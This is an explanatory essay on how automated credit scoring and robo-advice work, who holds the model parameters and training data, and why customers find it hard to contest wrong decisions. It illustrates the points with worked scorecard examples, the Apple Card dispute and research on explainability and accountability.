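# Contesting automated credit and investment decisions: access to model parameters and training data

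## What are the parameters and training data of an automated financial decision?

An automated financial decision is a choice about someone's credit or savings that a computer makes, with little or no human involvement, by applying a formula to recorded facts. In credit scoring, the most familiar kind, a lender uses an applicant's income and borrowing history to estimate how likely that person is to repay, then approves or refuses the loan based on that estimate. In investment, a service called a robo-adviser uses an algorithm to choose and rebalance a client's investments.

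Customers sometimes have good reason to think that an automated financial decision was wrong. To contest it, they need to know which facts about them it used, the numbers in the formula (the parameters), and the records of earlier customers used to estimate those numbers (the training data). This is difficult in large part because different companies often hold these things.

### From credit file to decision

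A lender that receives a loan application usually starts by buying the applicant's file from a credit bureau, a company that collects reports from lenders and debt collectors about how people handle their debts. The lender adds the income and other details from the application form and turns all this into *features*, the facts that a model uses as input. Some features, such as the number of missed payments, come straight from the file, while others have to be calculated. *AI FAQS*, a series of explainers from the American research centre FinRegLab, gives the example of credit utilisation, the share of a person's credit limit that is in use. If the limit in the bureau's file is wrong, the calculated share will be wrong too.

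The model uses the features to compute a score, here an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. FinRegLab explains that lenders then sort applicants into tiers of risk, decide which tiers to accept, and often charge the riskier ones more interest. In the simplest arrangement, the lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of repayment is below a single cut-off, the *threshold*. The threshold and the model's weights are both *parameters*, numbers that determine the system's output. People estimate the weights from data but choose the threshold themselves.

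The credit bureau holds the applicant's file, the model may belong to the lender or to a software vendor, and the lender normally sets the threshold. Upstart, a California company, for example, runs an online marketplace that arranges personal and car loans. According to the rating agency KBRA, the banks and credit unions that lend through it use Upstart's application pages, credit model and verification process, but make the loans under their own underwriting standards. Institutional investors bought 61% of the loans by value in the first half of 2026, the lending partners kept or bought 31%, and Upstart held the other 8%, according to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. Funders' target returns vary with their tolerance for risk. An applicant who has dealt with only one website may therefore be refused on the basis of a bureau's file, a vendor's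 weights, a bank's standards and an investor's tolerance for risk.

This chain may get shorter. Pape (2026) reports in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* that Upstart has applied for a national bank charter and that its own bank would replace the present lenders of record as the "primary originator". The vendor and the lender would then be the same company.

Reliance on vendors is common well beyond online lending. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey on the subject by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers. The survey found that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*. Only 24% of firms claimed to understand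 those third-party systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and they assessed themselves, so their true understanding could well be lower.

### Ana and Ben

A small invented scorecard shows how the parts fit together. It uses logistic regression; according to FinRegLab, most established credit models still use this or similar linear methods. Logistic regression calculates the log-odds of repayment, which are the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability of repaying divided by the probability of defaulting.

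**Log-odds of repayment = 0.2 + 0.04 × income in thousands − 3 × share of credit limit used − 1.2 if a debt collection is on file**

To get back to a probability, one computes 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The lender approves at a probability of 0.80 or more.

Ana earns 60,000 and uses 0.30 of her credit limit. Her file contains a debt collection that the bureau recorded by mistake. Her log-odds are 0.2 + 2.4 − 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62, and the lender refuses her. Without the collection, her log-odds would be 1.7 and her probability 0.85, and the lender would approve her. Ben has the same income and uses the same share of his limit, but his collection is real. His probability is also 0.62, and the lender refuses him too.

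The arithmetic does not distinguish between the two. The mistake about Ana is in the bureau's file, so studying the weights would not reveal it, but they do show whether it changed the decision. A weight of −1.2 cuts the odds of repayment to about 30% of what they would otherwise be. In this scorecard, that is as damaging as losing 30,000 of income or using another 40 percentage points of one's credit limit. If the weight had been −0.2, Ana's probability of repayment would have been about 0.82 even with the false collection on file, and she would not have been refused.

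Larger models cannot always be read this way. A decision tree applies a series of if-then rules. In FinRegLab's example, having fewer than five credit cards means low risk for a loan under $100,000, but for a bigger loan the cut-off is three. A third card therefore leaves an applicant for the smaller loan at low risk but makes an applicant for the bigger one high risk, so there is no single weight for cards to look up. A forest averages many such trees. Neural networks compute intermediate quantities from the inputs, and these may have no everyday meaning. Systems built on language models have billions of parameters. But machine learning is not always opaque. According to FinRegLab, a linear regression on hundreds of features selected by machine learning may be roughly as transparent as a conventional one.

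### The threshold is a policy

The figure of 0.80 comes from what the lender gains or loses on a loan, not from the data on borrowers. Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender 500 and a default costs it 2,000. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the expected profit on a loan is 500*p* − 2,000(1 − *p*), which is zero at *p* = 0.80. The lender expects to lose about 440 on a loan to Ben, whose probability of repayment is 0.62, and to make about 110 on a loan to Ana if her file is corrected.

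In general, the break-even threshold is the cost of a default divided by the sum of that cost and the gain on a repaid loan. If a default cost nine times the gain on a repaid loan, the threshold would be 0.90, and the lender would refuse Ana even if her file were correct. If it cost one and a half times the gain, the threshold would be 0.60. The lender would then approve both Ben and Ana, despite the error in Ana's file, and she might never have learned of it. A lender can also set its threshold above break-even out of caution, or below it to win market share.

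The lender can therefore refuse applicants who would probably repay. If the model is accurate, 62 out of every 100 applicants like Ben would repay, and the lender turns away all 100. Philosophers call accepting such errors inductive risk, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats the choice of how much of it to accept as an ethical decision for the lender. That seems right, though a lender will more often think of it as pricing. Under the paper's framework, an individual can't challenge the threshold itself on the evidence. Ben may think 0.80 is too strict, but that is a disagreement with the lender's policy, not with its estimate of him.

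Lending policy can also change while an applicant's circumstances stay the same. Upstart notes that lending partners and investors generally want higher returns in a downturn, which raises the interest rates offered. The company publishes an index of how much the economy is adding to the risk of its loans. In June 2026 the index was about 1.50, meaning roughly 50% more risk than in the baseline. Two people with identical files can therefore get different decisions in different months for reasons that appear in neither file.

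### Where the weights come from

The weights come from *training data*, the records of past customers and their loans. Each record has features like Ana's and a *label* for the outcome, such as "repaid" or "defaulted".

With a single feature, one can estimate the weight by hand. Suppose that 850 of 1,000 past borrowers without a collection repaid, as did 630 of 1,000 with one. The odds of repayment are 850 to 150 in the first group, or 5.67, and 630 to 370 in the second, or 1.70. The second figure is 0.30 times the first, and the weight is the natural logarithm of 0.30, or −1.2. This weight, which causes Ana's application to fail, summarizes how other people with collections behaved. With many features, a computer applies the same principle, searching for the set of weights that makes the recorded outcomes most probable.

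The weight also depends on how the lender labelled the borrowers. A lender has to decide whether a borrower who paid in full after four months of arrears counts as "repaid" or "defaulted". If it reclassified 50 of the 370 defaults in the example as "repaid", the weight would shrink from −1.2 to about −0.98, even though the borrowers' behaviour had not changed.

Only people who received a loan can have a repayment label. If the lender refuses Ana, it never learns that she would have repaid, so the data contains no record of the mistake that could later correct the model. Lenders try to fill this gap. Upstart widened its training data in 2025 and reported an accuracy gain more than 100 times as large on loans that it had not previously won. It also keeps some loans on its own books to test its models on newer products, in effect using its own money to obtain labels. By the end of that year,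 its training data had passed 100 million repayment events. With that much data, one customer's record barely changes a weight, and a customer who wants to dispute the weight needs to know about the records of many other borrowers.

### The robo-adviser's formula

An investment service has to decide how much of a client's money to put in stocks and how much in something safe. Economists have a standard rule for this, the Merton share:

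**Share in stocks = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)**

The expected excess return *m* is how much more stocks are expected to earn than the safe asset. The variance *v* measures how widely stock returns swing, and the risk aversion *A* measures how much the client minds the swings. The rule picks the portfolio with the highest value, defined as the portfolio's expected excess return minus half the risk aversion times its variance. For a portfolio with a share *w* in stocks, this value is *wm* − ½*Aw*²*v*. It is greatest where *m* = *Awv*, which is the formula above.

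If the expected excess return is 5%, risk aversion is 3 and the variance is 0.0324 (the square of an 18% standard deviation), the share in stocks is 0.05 ÷ (3 × 0.0324), or 51%.

The client sets one of these numbers indirectly, by answering questions about her goals and how well she tolerates risk. The firm converts her answers into a risk aversion using a method it chooses. A risk aversion of 2 would put 77% of her money in stocks, and a risk aversion of 5 would put 31% there. The firm sets the other two numbers, which matter just as much. If it lowers its return forecast from 5% to 4%, the share in stocks falls to 41%, the same as if the client's risk aversion had risen from 3 to 3.75. She cannot tell from the portfolio alone which of the two happened.

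Actual services use more assets and constraints than this, but they still separate the client's parameter from the firm's. Credit has no close equivalent, because applicants like Ana have no say in the threshold.

### Seeing, changing and disputing

*Read access* is the ability to see data or a parameter, and *write access* is the ability to change it. A customer may have read access to her credit file but not to the model's weights, and a loan officer may see a score without being able to change the data or parameters behind it. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS* on explainability in lending define a model's transparency by what its stakeholders need to know, which varies among them. Executives need to know whether a model is good enough to commit capital on, while lawyers and risk managers need to know whether it complies with the law and the firm's policies.

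Write access differs most in how many people a change touches.

| Item | Value in the examples | Who supplies or sets it | Whom a change affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | The applicant; the lender may check it | One applicant |
| Debt collection | On file | A debt collector, through the bureau | One applicant, at every lender that buys the file |
| Weights | 0.2, 0.04, −3, −1.2 | The vendor or lender, from training data | All applicants |
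| Threshold | 0.80 | The lender | All applicants |
| Risk aversion | 3 | The client, through the firm's questions | One client |
| Return forecast and variance | 5% and 0.0324 | The investment firm | All clients |

Deleting the false collection gets Ana her loan without affecting other applicants. Setting the weight on collections to zero would also get her the loan, but the model would then give Ben 0.85 too, even though his chance of repaying has not changed. A member of staff could instead make an *override*, replacing an input or the output in Ana's case alone. That would help her with this lender, but the bureau would keep selling the false record to others. A *what-if query*, which runs the model on different inputs to see what it would have decided, is a weaker substitute for reading the weights. One such query could show Ana that the collection was decisive without revealing any weights.

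Whether she should want that depends on whether she is contesting the decision or seeking recourse. *Contesting* a decision means arguing that it was wrong and should be reversed, while *recourse* means accepting it as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a different one. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a person seeking recourse grants that she would not have repaid the loan, whereas a person contesting the decision maintains that she would have. Researchers on explainable AI have studied recourse far more than contestation.

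Recourse suits Ben. He could clear his balances, which would lift his score to 0.802, just above the threshold, or raise his income to a little over 82,000. Ideally, the change would improve his real prospects of repaying as well as his score. The same advice would work for Ana's score too, but it would be an insult, because she would have to earn an extra 22,000 to make up for a debt she never had. She needs to see the entry in her file and have the bureau remove it. False entries are the easiest ground for contesting a decision to understand, but another possible ground is that equally accurate models can produce different decisions about the same person (*predictive multiplicity*).

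### How far lending and investing are automated

Estimates of how much lending happens without human involvement depend heavily on what is counted. At the high end, Upstart reports that 91% of the loans on its platform in the first half of 2026 were fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart", compared with 92% a year earlier. The figure covers only loans that were made, so it does not measure how many refusals a person reviewed.

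Banks' own figure is much lower. FT Longitude, a research firm, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026, and 10% said AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their banks, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). The survey's finding that 76% expected such decisions at scale within five years has drawn more attention, but executives' five-year forecasts are weak evidence, and the research was sponsored by SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks. Use of AI somewhere in the process is more common. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts it at 54% for credit risk modelling, including pilot projects. In business lending, AI tools now score borrowers and draft loan memos before a banker sees the request, often at banks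 that have not updated their rules to account for this, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026).

The questions in all these surveys are about AI, so the surveys probably understate automation. A bank that rejects applicants in seconds using a twenty-year-old logistic regression has automated the decision as fully as Upstart has, even if its executives wouldn't call the model AI.

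The contrast between use and autonomy is sharper in investment. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that 86% of British financial firms have adopted AI, up from 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), but that its use in autonomous trading remains limited. In the 2026 survey, 80% of firms have deployed AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with limited human direction, and 2% give them a high degree of autonomy, 凤凰网 reports. Fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, also said most current uses have limited autonomy, though she saw agents beginning to take on more discretion in trading strategies, according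 to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). These figures are a poor measure of how many small investors already have portfolios run by robo-advisers, because a robo-adviser that rebalances by a fixed formula does not need an agent.

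## How does automation weaken human accountability for credit and investment decisions?

Suppose that Ana, whose credit file contains a debt she never had, telephones the lender that refused her. The clerk who answers can see a score of 0.62 and a refusal. He did not make the decision, he does not know that the false debt tipped it, and his screen gives him no way to change it. Critics of automated finance think such calls fail because of how firms build these systems, and that a better clerk would not help much. Their argument has five steps:

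1. To hold someone to account for a decision, a customer needs a person who could have decided otherwise.
2. That person has to know the reasons for the decision, or be able to find them out.
3. Somebody has to be able to make that person answer for the decision and repair it.
4. Automation takes choice, knowledge and the duty to answer away from the people involved, or spreads them so thinly that nobody has enough of each.
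5. Customers can therefore hold people to account less well for automated decisions than for human ones.

The requirements of choice and knowledge come from moral philosophy. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) holds that an agent is responsible only if he knows the particular facts surrounding his action and can freely choose among alternatives. The requirement to answer for one's actions comes from political science. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) explains that Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a "forum", such as an oversight committee or a journalist. The actor has to explain itself to the forum and may suffer sanctions. A bank that explained itself to a regulator and paid a fine would satisfy this definition even if it left Ana without her loan, so the argument also requires repair.

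### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how the person responsible for a harm becomes hard to identify in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which she revisited with Cooper and colleagues. She called the main obstacle to accountability *many hands*. When many people contribute to a harm, its most obvious causes "do not converge with its locus of decision making".

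Ana's refusal is a good example, because everyone involved has an excuse that is more or less true. The bureau can say it passed on what a debt collector reported and refused nobody. The vendor can say debt collections really do predict default. The bank can say it applied the same threshold to her as to everyone else, and the clerk can say he only read out the result.

Machine learning involves more people in a decision. Some define the task, others choose the data, developers train many candidate models and pick the best by a measure they choose, and still others monitor the model in use. A harm can start at any of these stages, but Cooper and colleagues regard tracing it as a solvable technical problem.

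Secrecy between companies may be harder to overcome. Bednarz and Przhedetsky (2023) point out in *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It* that a lender using a vendor's tool may be unable to see the model or its data, and may have to rely on the vendor's word that the tool is fair. Most firms in the Bank of England survey were in that position. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) write in *Explaining Explainability* that opacity also makes it hard for a bank to tell whether a particular score is wrong and to override it. The company that has to answer to Ana may therefore be unable to explain its decision.

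Nissenbaum also complained that programmers excused their errors as unavoidable "bugs". Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even a good model misclassifies some people and its developers can say so in advance. The lender that refused Ana expects to turn away some good borrowers, and in its records she looks like one of them. Her case is different because someone could have prevented the error by checking a file, but the lender's error rate would not prompt anyone to look.

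### Is there a responsibility gap?

When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to find the person responsible. Matthias argues that for some machines there is no such person at all. Normally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does unless it fails to work as the manufacturer specified, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning in use can behave in ways that neither could predict. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts its own parameters to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, which could not have foreseen or prevented that particular wait. He calls the result a *responsibility gap*.

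Little of this applies to an ordinary lender. A scorecard like Ana's keeps the same weights until someone replaces them, and anyone with read access can see the −1.2. Matthias sees no great problem where people can inspect and correct what a system has stored. A neural network is closer to what worries him, because he thinks one can find out what it has learned only by trying it on test cases. In credit, though, test cases reveal a lot, and the clerk would learn most of what he needs to know about Ana from a single what-if query.

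The argument also depends on whether the lender could foresee an error, but a customer mainly needs the error corrected. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not rule out a mistake by one of them. That is true, but the lender does not need to have foreseen the error in Ana's case to correct it once she reports it. A lender that leaves a reported error in place has made a new decision. The lender also chose its threshold of 0.80 knowing roughly how many good borrowers it would lose. People still make the choice that, according to the argument, has disappeared, but they never speak to applicants.

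### Do reviewers defer to the score?

A common safeguard is to have staff review the model's recommendations. This could restore both choice and knowledge, because a person can consider facts that the model has no input for. A post on the Blog of the APA (2023) points out that a computer cannot take in new kinds of data. If Ana produced a letter from the debt collector admitting the mistake, a loan officer could read it, but the scorecard has no field for it.

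Reviewers help only if they can tell wrong scores from right ones. Suppose a model refuses 100 people, 10 of them wrongly. A reviewer who overrides one refusal in five at random will, on average, correct 2 of the 10 wrongful refusals and approve 18 people who were rightly refused. Her 20% override rate would look like independent judgment, but she would add nine mistakes for each one she corrected.

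The most relevant experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), had a similar result. It involved 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy, about half of them from banking. The bankers chose whom to lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to repay. The bankers' pay depended on the repayment.

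About a third of the professionals decided alone. The rest saw recommendations from one of two AI models. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" model left both out. The experimenters told these participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two models equally often, but did not follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI.

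Participants did not defer blindly to the AI, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as aversion to algorithms. The recommendations still affected their decisions. Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for more guidance on when to override the AI and said they had too little feedback to judge whether it was right. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination. Deference could well be stronger in a real bank, because the stakes in the experiment were only a few euros and choosing independently between two applicants is easier than reversing a refusal already on the screen.

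*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) offers contrary evidence from a field experiment in admissions at a selective college, where each applicant's score came from one of two models chosen at random. Neither model was clearly better, and the choice between them had no detectable effect on reviewers' decisions. However, unlike a lender with a cut-off score, the college used scores only as a rough guide to where reviewers should direct their attention, and trained staff read every file before a final decision.

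*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) compares American mortgage lenders' decisions with the recommendations of automated underwriting systems. Bhutta and colleagues noted in a 2021 draft that lenders often impose tougher standards than those systems do. This shows some independence from the software, but a tougher standard may just be a second rule that gives the clerk no more discretion than before.

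These studies suggest that reviewers may lack the information they need to disagree with scores in the right cases. They do not support the claim that people automatically obey scores. None of them tested what loan officers do when a score is wrong because of a false entry, which is what Ana would want to know. On most of Upstart's loans, no one at the company reviews the score.

### Who takes the blame

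Blame sometimes falls on a person who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. She accepts that the operators made mistakes, but thinks the coverage let off the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored faulty equipment for weeks.

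Her cases come from nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars, so applying the idea to lending takes some guesswork. She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, but most loan refusals are private, and nobody outside the bank sees the clerk fail to stop one. A banker who signs a loan memo drafted by an AI tool is more exposed to blame. If the banker overrides the model to approve a loan and the borrower defaults, the mistake is attributed to her, but if she follows the model and refuses someone who would have repaid, nobody finds out. These incentives would push her towards following the score even if she did not trust it.

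An article on AIhub adds that staff also do a lot of quiet corrective work that prevents failures, and that the AI gets the credit for it. If so, a firm could conclude from its low error rate that it needs fewer reviewers, and lose the people who kept the rate low.

### The Apple Card

Many of these problems came up at once in a 2019 dispute over the Apple Card, which Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs had launched that August. Advertisements said that Apple had created the card, "not a bank", but Goldman set the credit policy, made the lending decisions and ran customer service, and the credit bureau TransUnion supplied the credit reports.

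On 7 November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. Wieczner and Morris (2019), in *Fortune*, put her limit at $57.24. His wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, wrote in *About the Apple Card* (2019) that she had no debts, had never paid late, and had a higher credit score than her husband. Representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score", and she said she had "No way to make my case." Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported that his limit was ten times his wife's, and wrote in a tweet quoted by PaymentsJournal that it was "Hard to get to a human for a correction".

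The representatives' answer fits what Nissenbaum called the computer as scapegoat. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a part in the harm but has no intentions. Goldman's response shows that people at the bank had been able to act all along. Within days, it reviewed both women's files again and raised their limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before they could appeal. A manager told Jamie Heinemeier Hansson about her new limit but gave her no real explanation, and she attributed her success to privilege.

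The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation and published its findings, the *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), 16 months after the first tweets. Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants, and ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They found no evidence of deliberate discrimination and no unlawful *disparate impact*, where a seemingly neutral policy produces worse outcomes for a protected group. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results.

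When the regulator asked, Goldman could identify the factors behind its decision for every person who had complained, such as income, missed payments or the share of existing credit in use. Spouses' credit files differed, although many couples had assumed that sharing finances entitled them to equal limits. In some cases, for example, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. The regulator criticised the bank for poor transparency and customer service, and noted that it had been under pressure to launch by a set date. US law required lenders to explain refusals, but not the size of the limit they granted.

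The inquiry cleared Goldman of unlawful discrimination, but that does not mean each decision was right. The regression compared people with equivalent credit characteristics, so it took those characteristics as given. If a wife has a thin credit history because the couple put the mortgage in her husband's name, that counts as a legitimate difference in the test. The regulator recognised this wider problem and said its findings did not disprove unequal access to credit. The regulator also did not say in its report whether Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's original limit was correct. Goldman may have found a mistake, or it may have wanted the bad publicity to stop.

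Apple and Goldman later introduced a programme that gave rejected applicants instructions for improving their credit. More than 70,000 people enrolled, and nearly 5,000 had won approval by the time of the report. The programme offers recourse, but it is of little use to an applicant who thinks the bank misjudged her.

The bank knew, or could find out, why its model decided as it did, so the case counts against the view that nobody can know this. But the representatives who spoke to customers either did not know or would not say, and the bank changed the women's limits because famous men complained in public.

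### Putting names on trades

A refused credit applicant at least knows that something has happened, but an investor may not. If returns follow a bell curve, the portfolio from the previous section, with 51% in stocks, will do worse than the safe asset in about 39% of years. If the firm misread the client's answers and put 77% of her money in stocks, the expected excess return and the swings would both be about 50% larger, so the portfolio would still fall behind in about 39% of years. A losing year is therefore not by itself evidence that the firm made a mistake, although a very deep loss might be.

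Records therefore matter more in investment, and European law requires detailed ones. Investment firms must report their transactions to a national regulator, normally by the end of the next working day. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/590, the report has one field for who within the firm was responsible for the investment decision and another for who was responsible for executing it. In each field, the firm enters either a person's national identifier or a code for an algorithm. It must give each algorithm a unique code and use that code consistently. If a person and an algorithm both took part in executing the trade, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set beforehand. When a robo-adviser rebalances a portfolio under the client's mandate, the algorithm's code can therefore appear where a fund manager's identifier would otherwise be.

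The code in the report makes it much easier to find out which system caused a trade, but it does not make the algorithm accountable. Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because responsibility belongs to the people who develop, own and operate them. The code also does not show who last changed the algorithm's parameters. That was the crucial fact at the hedge fund Two Sigma, where an employee altered trading models without authorisation. The report goes to the regulator, so the client never sees it.

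Britain's Senior Managers regime identifies individuals who can be held accountable. Regulators must approve the people in the most senior posts, and each of them has a written statement of their responsibilities. The regime grew out of a parliamentary inquiry into the financial crisis, which complained in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Shared responsibility was therefore a problem in banking well before machine learning. The regime has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms, including consumer lenders and investment advisers, since December 2019.

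If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator must show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Not knowing the model's weights is therefore no defence in itself. But when most firms rely on their vendors' assurances, a manager who did the same can argue that she acted reasonably. She also owes her explanation to the regulator, so neither Ana nor an investor can use the regime to demand one from her.

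### Liable firms and logged models

Defenders of automation reply that a firm remains liable whatever software it uses. Goldman could not have escaped a discrimination claim by blaming its model. According to a statement in MacDailyNews (2019) at the start of the investigation, an algorithm that discriminates, "intentionally or not", breaks New York law. In the EU, the 2023 SCHUFA judgment extended this principle to credit bureaus by treating a score as itself a decision if lenders draw heavily on it.

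This reply refutes the premise that automation leaves nobody accountable, at least where the law recognises the harm and a regulator takes an interest. It is less helpful for repairing the harm to an individual applicant. Liability works well for a pattern across 400,000 applicants, but a single wrong refusal may break no lending law if the lender correctly applied its policy to a file containing false information.

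Another reply disputes the premise about knowledge, on the grounds that a model is easier to examine than a loan officer. A lender that keeps its model and its records can run Ana's application again without the collection, which it couldn't do with a loan officer's decision. Auditors can also use loan records to find a model's errors. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online lending platform and found that loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to other groups. The paper traced this to the model, which overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers.

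In the mortgage study by Bhutta and colleagues, by contrast, most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals disappeared once they accounted for recorded risk factors, but 1 to 2 percentage points remained. Unobserved factors explained at least part of this remainder. It is hard to say how much of the rest was prejudice, because lenders do not record everything their staff see and think. The reply therefore refutes the idea that the reasons for automated decisions are unknowable. However, it doesn't give customers or clerks access to those reasons, and Coots and colleagues needed the platform's proprietary data.

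Some defenders of automation say that people make worse decisions. According to the New York report, before the US banned sex discrimination in lending in the 1970s, credit managers relied on "judgment" or "intuition", and women typically needed a man to co-sign. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans and much worse on risky and complex ones. This is in tension with a case study by the Berlin research institute HIIG, which calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, by Gao, Yi and Zhang, also found that a policy of relying more on algorithms expanded mortgage lending considerably with little change in default risk.

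These results are a good reason not to hand every decision back to loan officers. But they don't refute any of the premises about accountability, because a lower error rate does not determine who answers for the errors that remain. It may even make those errors harder to correct, since the more reliable a model is, the more reasonable it will seem to a clerk to assume that the caller with the false debt is mistaken.

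## What does it take to show that a decision is wrong?

Suppose Ana reaches someone at the lender who can reverse her refusal. That person will want a reason, and there is little agreement on what should count as one. When the Australian government proposed contestability as a principle of AI ethics in 2019, companies, academics and community groups sent in submissions. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the 65 that discussed it. The writers generally saw contestability as a way to protect individuals, but they disagreed on what it was.

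Freiesleben and colleagues propose holding lenders to their own standards. They expect customers and lenders to resolve most disputes by negotiation, outside the courts. A customer's best hope is then to show that the lender has failed at what it set out to do.

### Wrong about the person, or wrong on the facts

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. By that standard, refusing someone who would have repaid is a mistake, however good the reasons for it were. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision *normatively* incorrect. But a lender cannot know in advance who will repay, so it approves people whose features make repayment likely enough to meet its threshold. A decision is *epistemically* incorrect if it differs from the one that the person's true features warrant at that threshold.

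Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that a person with features *x* repays. The epistemically correct decision is to approve if *p*(*x*) exceeds the threshold. The lender doesn't know *p* and can't be certain of *x*. It uses a model's estimate of *p* and the features recorded in the person's file, and an error in either can produce the wrong decision.

We assume for now that the invented scorecard is accurate. Ana's true features give her a 0.85 probability of repaying, so her refusal is epistemically incorrect. Ben's give him 0.62, so his refusal is epistemically correct, although there is a 62% chance that it is normatively incorrect. Ana's refusal could still be normatively correct by luck, if she would have lost her job next spring and defaulted.

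Nobody can prove a normative error on the day of a refusal, because there is no outcome to use as evidence. Most of the argument is therefore about what decision the person's features justify.

### Why an explanation is rarely enough

Many researchers hoped that explanations of a model's decisions would help people contest them. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that companies give people *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. If the lender has recorded her income wrongly, she now knows which record to dispute. Wachter and colleagues point out that she might otherwise have to check tens of thousands of items of data.

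Freiesleben and colleagues examine a more ambitious use of explanations, in which the customer argues that the model itself has made a mistake. She compares the explanation with an intuition about how a good model would behave, such as that similar people should get the same decision. To illustrate, they trained a decision tree on the German Credit data, a public set of 1,000 loan records. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should hardly matter, and any effect should count against the applicant.

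That tree is clearly flawed. It was correct on 68% of the test cases, while approving everyone would have been correct on 70%, so a real lender would be unlikely to use it. But this doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. Perhaps the applicant deserved a refusal at both amounts, and the tree's mistake was to approve the larger one.

A toy model proves the general point. Suppose a single feature *x*, between 0 and 1, equals the true probability of repaying, and the approval threshold is 0.5. A faulty model estimates the probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise. It refuses an applicant at 0.20, whose estimate is 0.40, and approves one at 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. The refused applicant may rightly insist that two such similar people should get the same decision. Her intuition is sound and the explanation is accurate, but the correct decision for both is refusal,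 so the error they expose is the other applicant's approval.

The same thing happens with *LIME*, a method that varies a person's inputs slightly, records how the model's output changes, and fits a linear formula to the results to give each feature a local weight. In the toy model, an applicant at 0.60 would find that a higher *x* lowers the estimate, which is backwards. The estimate of 0.80 is also wrong. But the decision is right, because the model approves this applicant and 0.60 is above the threshold.

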